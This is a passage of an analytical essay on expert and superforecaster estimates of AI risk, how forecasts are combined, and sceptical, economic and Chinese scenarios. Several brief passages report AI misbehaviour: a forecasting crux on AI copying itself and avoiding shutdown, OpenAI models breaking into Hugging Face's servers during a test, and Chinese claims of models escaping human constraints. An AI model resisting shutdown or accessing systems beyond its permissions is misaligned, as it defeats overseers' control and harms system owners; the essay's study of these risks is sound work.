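These chances shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent, because many of them could be the same event. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out an unsafe model and criminals used it to black out a continent, an expert could count that one disaster under competition, cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and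 weak governance. Treating the 18 risks that the panel put at 10% or more as independent, each with exactly a 10% chance, would give an 85% chance of at least one happening. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and warn readers not to infer one.

### The list came from a shared source

Saeri and colleagues took their list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 types. Slattery was also the lead author of that work. A broad list makes it less likely that the panel overlooked something, but the experts could only rate risks that earlier writers had already named. The ratings are findings, because experts were free to call any of the risks negligible, but the mere inclusion of competition, cyberattacks and misalignment in the study is not.

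Some of the definitions the panel read also include a conclusion. They describe competitive dynamics as an AI race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", and governance failure as oversight that fails "to keep pace with AI development". These are close to the recurring claims that rivalry erodes safety and that governments react late. An expert who doubted that racing makes AI less safe could express that only by giving the risk a low severity. The panel's high rating for competition is some evidence that experts believe the link, but it doesn't show how many would have proposed it unprompted.

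In a comment on Slattery's forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. Putting that question to the experts would provide a useful control. If they gave much the same chance of a $100 billion loss from fraud or false information of any kind, we would learn little from their answers about how much risk AI adds.

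### Applying the checks

Neither the paper nor its supplement includes first-round results, and the team's public chart of the ratings, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, uses data from round three, so readers can't tell from these how far the panel converged. Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are in a public online repository. If it includes the first round, anyone could measure the change.

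It is too early to check the forecasts' accuracy because they run to 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", but for an estimate of 10%, that range runs from 1% to 100%.

Conformity was probably weaker than in the early RAND format. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers, so keeping them took no effort. Some panellists also argued with the feedback, and one dismissed other people's explanation of biased AI as a "mere hand-waving argument". But the team chose which comments to publish, and without the earlier ratings nobody can tell how often a comment changed someone's answer.

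Drop-outs are unlikely to explain the main results. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished every round and 58 didn't, and the paper doesn't compare the two groups. But even if the 58 would have put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 5%, and made up the same share of those who rated it as of the full panel, adding them would lower the average only from 21.5% to about 18%.

Individual answers varied widely. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and with that many people, the published interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. A panel in which 70% of experts said 5% and 30% said 60% would have the same average and nearly the same spread. The actual answers may form a long tail instead of two groups, but they can't all have been close to 20%, and the typical expert probably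 gave a figure well below the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

The experts seem to agree more on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, especially about extreme ratings. The test for consensus may exaggerate the agreement on extreme ratings. It required 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% to be exactly on it (the supplement gives 50%). If the median is 5 out of 5, at least half the ratings must be 5s, so the panel almost meets the second condition automatically, whereas it could easily fail with a median of 3. But the first condition is easier to meet with a median of 3, which allows ratings from 2 to 4, than with a median of 5, which allows only 4s and 5s, so the net effect is unclear.

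When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity, where only experts who studied that risk gave ratings. This suggests the results depend partly on which experts answer each question.

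The paper doesn't break down the ratings by profession or region. Among the experts whose region it gives, 79% were from North America or Europe and only two were from Africa, so most regional comparisons would be meaningless. North Americans and Europeans could be compared, but only roughly 40 and 33 of them, respectively, rated a given risk, and the answers varied so widely that a gap smaller than about 12 points could easily be due to chance. A comparison between the nine people from frontier AI companies and the 102 from universities would be even less precise.

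## Forecasting tournaments in which experts and superforecasters disagreed

Almost everyone on the Delphi panel had worked on AI risk for years, so the panel couldn't show whether outsiders who studied the same arguments would agree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people whom researchers have selected for their unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly on questions about politics and economics.

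### How the 2022 tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasoning before giving their last answers. The organisers therefore knew what participants thought before anyone had tried to persuade them.

Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because a prize would come too late to motivate forecasters and no one could collect it after an extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' judgments. In this method, called "reciprocal scoring", two groups of skilled forecasters each predict the other's answer. If both groups are trying to work out the truth, each group's best prediction of the other's answer should be close to its own best estimate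 of the truth.

The XPT paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts well. The bonuses gave participants a reason to engage with the other group, but they can't correct an error that everyone shares. If both groups have read the same misleading report, the forecasters who repeat its conclusion will predict each other's forecasts accurately and earn a bonus.

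The medians for 2100 were far apart. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

AI experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups were closest on nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the disagreement was therefore probably about how dangerous the world is in general and had little to do with knowledge of AI.

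### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views". They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't be proved wrong in their lifetime. In support of this, people strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Sceptics have the same freedom, because a forecast of 0.38% for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

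Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament was therefore a weaker test of the arguments than four months of paid debate might suggest.

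Selection also complicates the comparison. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised for participants in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on the movement's online forum. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore partly reflects involvement in that community, and the tournament's results can't show how much of it comes from expertise.

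The wording of the questions may have pushed everyone's forecasts in the same direction. One commenter pointed to a survey of the public, described in the full report, in which asking for extinction risks as odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less. That is likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter for a forecast of 0.38%, and averaging the forecasts would not remove an error they all shared because of the question's wording.

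### The search for questions that divide them

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published the same study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, so the two reports count as one.

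The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. A good crux has an answer that is uncertain and would change the estimate considerably. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, would raise it to 30% if a test went badly, and thinks there is a 25% chance the test will go badly. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to about 17% if the test goes well. On average, they expect the result to move their estimate by five percentage points, up or down. If they were already 99% sure how the test would go, they would expect to learn almost nothing from it.

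One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet the groups' own estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the distant future, so a large part of the dispute was about when things might go wrong. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

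### What lasting disagreement implies

The disagreement suggests that neither the case for a high risk nor the case for a low risk was strong enough to convince everyone who examined it carefully. If the case for a high risk had been that strong, more superforecasters should have accepted it. The experts, in turn, heard the superforecasters' objections and kept their own figures. This conclusion is limited, because a sound argument can fail to persuade a tired volunteer reading someone's hasty notes, and the evidence has changed a great deal since 2022.

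People can accept the same evidence and still disagree widely because they started far apart. In the 2023 study, the concerned group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the sceptics put it at 0.12% (about 1 to 832), so their odds differed by a factor of 208. Suppose both groups see a result that they agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Correct updating would move the concerned group to 71% and the sceptics to 1.2%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 208, but the gap in percentage points would have more than tripled.

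Their different starting points seem to come partly from different methods. One commenter on the XPT summarised the dispute as a choice between reasoning from how AI works (the "inside" view) and reasoning from how often predictions of this kind come true (the "outside" view). The same commenter quoted the report's finding that the most and least concerned participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, even though they disagreed about the century as a whole.

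The disagreement between the tournament's two groups doesn't prove that they were independent, because groups that disagree about 2100 can still overlook the same things about next year.

### Finding shared information in a set of forecasts

Forecasting researchers have several ways to allow for dependence, one of which makes the average more confident. Suppose three forecasters each start at 50% and each read a different report that is three times as likely to exist if some claim is true as if it is false. Each will say 75%, so their average will also be 75%. But someone who had read all three reports would multiply the odds by three for each report, reaching 27 to 1, or about 96%. Moving the average away from the starting point to reflect this is called extremising. Tetlock's earlier forecasting project used it successfully in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies.

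Now suppose the three forecasters all read the same report. They have only one piece of evidence between them, so 75% is the right answer. Someone who extremised to 96% on a hundred such claims would expect about four errors but make about 25.

In intermediate cases, if the forecasters' errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, the right adjustment is to multiply the average log odds by the effective number of sources. With an error correlation of 0.5, three forecasters count as 1.5 independent ones, so average odds of 3 to 1 become about 5.2 to 1, or 84%. Tetlock found that extremising helped teams of superforecasters much less than ordinary teams, presumably because the superforecasters had already shared what they knew.

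Forecasts of AI catastrophe are also hard to combine because there is no agreed starting probability. Two forecasters with separate evidence might both say 10%. If they both started at 50%, their evidence lowered their estimates, and combining it gives about 1%. If they both started at 1%, their evidence raised their estimates, and combining it gives about 55%. Extremising the opinions of a dozen scenario teams would therefore require knowing each team's starting probability as well as what it had read.

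Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) developed a model that splits forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what later happens, and noise is the part that doesn't. The model also estimates how strongly forecasts within a group depend on each other. Satopää and colleagues applied it to four years of tournament data and found that training people, putting them in teams and selecting superforecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise. The model needs many questions with known answers to separate bias, information and noise, and most scenario exercises have produced hardly any.

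Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019) found a way to detect shared information without knowing the correct answers. Organisers ask each person for their own estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. Suppose a large group has read a public report that puts an AI milestone in 2035. Each person also has a private clue, and the clues average 2029. If people give the report and their own clue equal weight, their estimates will average 2032.

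When people predict the others' average, they know that the others have also read the report, but they can only guess at the others' private clues. Their best guess about a stranger's clue is their own estimate, so they predict a date halfway between the report's 2035 and their own estimate, or 2033.5 on average. The actual average is 2032, which is 1.5 years earlier than people predicted and shows that the private clues point to an earlier date than the report. Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, moves the average further in that direction. If organisers know that people gave the clues half the weight, they can divide the 1.5-year gap by 0.5, move the average three years earlier and recover 2029. A cautious version moves the average only by the gap itself, to 2030.5.

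If people have no private clues, the two averages are the same and the method leaves the group's figure unchanged. It can also fail when people misjudge each other's forecasts. In the XPT, the participants most concerned about AI overestimated others' forecasts. Pivoting would lower the group's figure in response, even if they overestimated because they mixed mainly with people who agreed with them. Still, adding one question to a survey takes little effort, and organisers of future expert panels could learn a lot from it.

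### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had expected much less from AI than it achieved, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* reports. This is how likely they had thought the actual results:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
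|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Averaging the two groups' probabilities gives about 17%, which is less accurate than using the experts alone, because both groups erred in the same direction. Extremising would have been even less accurate. Doubling the log odds, as if two independent groups had each started from a prior of 50%, lowers the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad to 0.9%.

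On climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did and were further from the truth, so their better results on AI don't show that they are better forecasters in general. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected more technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

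The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so some of their errors cancelled out. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so short-run accuracy in these data doesn't help settle the argument about extinction.

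### The expert panel since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, about 60 superforecasters and the general public. The panel is less tied to AI safety than the XPT's experts were, though its policy specialists include people from RAND and Epoch AI.

In late 2025, the median expert again underestimated AI progress, predicting that AI would solve 33% of problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One commenter objected that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. This is a fair reason not to read too much into one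 score. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The spring 2026 survey asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The three groups differ greatly in expertise but gave nearly the same answer, which looked far too low within three weeks.

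Experts and superforecasters have both raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their summer 2025 and spring 2026 forecasts of that impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts moved up by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. Assuming AGI arrives this century, superforecasters now give a median year of 2047, earlier than the experts' 2050. The two groups have converged without either persuading the other, probably because both watched the same events.

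Experts and superforecasters have also converged on some dangers. In the most recent of these surveys, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Many scenario exercises also include a cyberattack, and these forecasts give that choice some support from people who didn't design the exercises, though the forecasters could have read about them.

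These figures allow a rough comparison with the Delphi study. LEAP's experts think that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by that date. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% over a similar period for dangerous capabilities alone, with the threshold for fatalities set at more than a million deaths. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with medians, and the Delphi panel also counted more kinds of harm. Even so, the panel of AI risk specialists gave the higher number.

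LEAP's experts are much less worried than the XPT's AI experts were about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP's median forecasts as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. For 2100, LEAP's experts give 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The XPT's AI experts had said 12%, before ChatGPT and without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's lower figures are good evidence that the choice of experts affects forecasts at least as much as four years of news.

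The panel's forecasts depend on respondents understanding long questions, and they may not always do so. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The question asked in part what the panel would later judge to have happened, which isn't the same as what will happen. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stand.

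### Errors in the same direction

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

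Todd sits on the LEAP panel and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he still underestimated progress on the FrontierMath benchmark. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July.

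The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The LEAP panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

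The groups mostly missed on the same side. If their errors were unrelated, some groups should have guessed too high when others guessed too low. Shared reading within the AI safety community can't explain all of this correlation, because few superforecasters in the XPT had ties to effective altruism, most machine learning researchers don't work on safety, and the public's forecasts were among the lowest. These groups also disagree about AI's dangers and have little to do with each other. Nobody has yet reliably measured how strongly their errors are correlated.

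These dozens of misses aren't independent evidence, because a single advance, such as training language models to reason at length, can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. Everyone who failed to foresee that advance will be wrong on all of them. Such a surprise can also cause correlated errors among people who reasoned well and never influenced each other.

Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests a more ordinary common cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread benchmark charts, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People looking at the same charts could make both mistakes independently. Superforecasters also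 had reason to guess low because assuming little change works well on most questions.

Forecasters close to the AI safety community did better on capability. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Epoch AI found that respondents predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a set of machine learning research tasks, though they guessed 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark where AI reached 82%. Their success shows that at least some of the progress was foreseeable a year ahead. But like people who thought them alarmist, they underestimated revenue from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion, about half the actual figure.

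*AI 2027* also made errors in both directions, somewhat overestimating overall progress by the summer of 2026 but underestimating revenue. As Todd points out, the scenario had the top AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

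A scenario team that wanted to correct for its own community's bias in 2022 might reasonably have invited superforecasters to review its assumptions. The superforecasters would have given the team a very different opinion about the danger of extinction. Their forecasts of how soon AI would win a gold medal in mathematics would have moved the team further from the truth.

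## Scenarios written by sceptics, economists and Chinese institutions

Superforecasters came from outside the AI safety community, but they answered questions that insiders had written. Sceptical computer scientists, economists and Chinese writers have produced their own accounts. If these contain the same claims as *AI 2027* or RAND's games, the agreement could be better evidence than another exercise by the same people, depending on how independent the writers are of the AI safety community.

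### AI as Normal Technology

The best-known sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They describe what they see as the median outcome but give no probabilities, because they think there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on.

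Their argument about speed separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and their spread through society. Invention has been fast, but other factors limit the speed of the later steps. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A reader could therefore accept METR's whole trend and still doubt that AI will transform the economy by 2030.

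Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with *AI 2027* about where the danger lies. *AI 2027* expects very capable AI to gain power, so its main concern is giving that AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from gaining that power, using audits, limits on access and automatic shut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers once gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out an impact after more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one.

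OpenAI's models complicated this argument in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had trusted them to access. But researchers had lowered the models' safety restrictions for a test. Developers also now know about the problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn in roughly this way. One incident isn't enough to decide between the two views.

They agree that companies racing each other often cut corners, and cite steamboats and meatpacking as examples. They add that regulation ended those races, and that Waymo, the most careful of the four self-driving car companies they compare, did best. They see little reason for countries to race each other into using AI carelessly, since most of the accidents would happen at home. However, they leave out military AI, which makes up much of the US-China rivalry in the other exercises, so their essay is weak evidence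 against that rivalry.

They believe that many people share some version of their view but never wrote it down because it seemed too obvious. If so, published scenarios overrepresent people who expect something dramatic, as in the example of 100 analysts of whom only the worried ones write.

The essay has some connection to the network. Narayanan and Kapoor thank Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, for feedback on drafts. They plainly kept their own opinions, but they knew the AI safety literature and were arguing with it.

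### How the sceptics' view has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. That exception makes the thesis harder to refute, because Narayanan and Kapoor could apply it to an explosion in AI progress. Much of the dispute therefore now depends on claim 2, about automated AI research.

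Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks that a program can check and open-ended work. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

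In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers little protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They still oppose strict limits on who can have powerful AI, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones, and would rather help defenders prepare. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their view of safety. His position is coherent, since their arguments on the two subjects rest on different evidence.

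### What the opponents agreed on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a Washington think tank. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who also attended, then drafted a statement, and both teams rewrote it until they were satisfied. The statement became *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). "Strong AGI" in the statement means AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

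| Both sides accept | They still dispute |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether current systems are leading to strong AGI |
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | Whether anyone could build it in a laboratory, without slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will probably reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon | How far those scores predict performance in real jobs |
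| In 2029, AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Whether those failures will probably end within ten years or last much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it will matter |
| Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| Today's AI must not control critical systems | Nothing stated, though the *AI 2027* team might hand over some decisions later |
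| Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits | Nothing stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | How fast it will happen |
| A secret explosion in AI capability would be dangerous | Whether automated AI research would cause one |

Agreement between opponents is usually stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because an opponent is less likely to endorse a false claim to be agreeable. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If an ally would endorse it 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, their endorsement raises its probability to only 54%. If an opponent would endorse it 60% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it is false, their endorsement raises it to 80%.

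Not all eleven points deserve this extra weight. The second is close to true by definition. The fifth includes the words "at least", so people who expect AI to matter about as much as the internet can agree with it, as can people who expect humans to lose control. Even the admission that alignment is unsolved was fairly easy for both sides to make, since each uses it to support its own position. *AI 2027* treats it as evidence of how urgent the problem is, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a reason not to rely on alignment.

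The points on which one side had to concede something are more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that AI would soon master most benchmarks. The *AI 2027* team conceded that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though "only barely", since their median dates were then 2030, 2033 and 2035.

That second concession now looks wrong. A year later, the *AI 2027* authors expected AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Both sides had also agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to reconcile with that expectation, although it is mathematics and not laboratory science. Despite their disagreements, both sides had underestimated how quickly AI would advance.

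The two teams had plenty of opportunity to do so. Both are American, watch the same few companies, and were looking at the models and benchmarks of 2025. Carlini had commented on drafts of *AI as Normal Technology* before he brought the teams together.

### Economists with ready-made scenarios

In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met for two days in Boston at the Threshold 2030 conference. The organisers gave them three levels of AI capability for 2030. In the first, AI resembles the chatbots of 2024 but works better. In the second, it beats people at 95% of well-defined tasks but still needs supervision. In the third, it beats them at all mental work. The organisers asked attendees to set aside their own expectations about the technology and work out what would happen to jobs, wages and prices.

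Rising capability was therefore an input to the exercise, so the exercise can't count as economists' support for claim 1. Its output was the attendees' views on the economic effects. They thought AI would enrich the owners of capital and technology companies, and hit some occupations much harder than others. In the third scenario, some imagined 40% unemployment.

Their forecasts from their own beliefs were far more moderate. By 2030 they expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians, a 2% increase in global unemployment and a stable share of income going to workers. If the 2% is an average forecast in percentage points, and unemployment could only stay at about 5% or rise to 40%, they gave the rise a chance of about 6%. If it is a median forecast, that chance could be anything below 50%.

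The conference was less of an outside check than its list of economists suggests. Convergence Analysis, which founded the study group that CFG joined, hosted the conference with the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded it. People from OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the OECD attended, as did people from CFG, which was then called ICFG and was drafting its own scenarios.

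On slow diffusion, though, the attendees reached much the same view as Narayanan and Kapoor six months before their essay appeared, so they can't have copied it. But sceptics have common sources too. Both groups reasoned from earlier technologies, and both will be wrong if AI spreads unlike any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor take their electricity example from the economic historian Paul David, and attendees who expected little change in workers' share of income pointed out that it had stayed flat through the internet revolution.

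Economists aren't uniformly sceptical. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes the statement "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed in July 2026. The statement is four sentences long, so the signatures don't amount to 200 separate analyses.

### Chinese accounts

In November, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language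 on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, although some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

*Qiushi*'s website later ran extracts from the essay as two more articles, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) on the dangers and *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) on the remedies, so someone searching for Chinese warnings could easily count the same essay three times.

Qing Yuan cites no Western work on AI risk. The essay's only named sources are speeches by Xi Jinping and World Bank statistics. It offers its own evidence, including automated AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026. It also blames incompatible national reporting rules for delays in dealing with flaws in open-source models, which hurt companies in dozens of countries. But it doesn't name the cities or the models, so outsiders can't check whether these are new cases or ones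 that Western writers already cite.

An earlier commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), makes clear where its ideas came from. It begins with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, then uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that people lose control completely. The opposing view comes from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

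Zhong's commentary and Qing Yuan's essay share a long passage, word for word, about building laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The passage most likely comes from the speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July, which both texts also quote. The editors named on Zhong's commentary also planned the web extracts of Qing Yuan's essay. Chinese official texts that call for human control of AI may therefore amount to a single source.

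Western documents also reach China by other routes. In March 2026, Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) presented a RAND report of the same name to Chinese readers. Warnings from Anthropic researchers drew attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), though Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

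Whether agreement between opponents such as China and the United States deserves extra weight depends on the claim. Qing Yuan supports cooperation through the United Nations and objects to export controls. Beijing would favour both positions whether or not AI was dangerous, so Qing Yuan's support for international cooperation is weak evidence that AI safety requires it. The warning about human survival is less convenient for a country with its own frontier developers, but the essay doesn't ask them to slow down, so the warning places little burden on them.

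Chinese developers may have better evidence on self-improving AI, because they can observe their own models. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though an ambition to automate research doesn't show that research has measurably accelerated. Thorbecke (2026) adds in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend.

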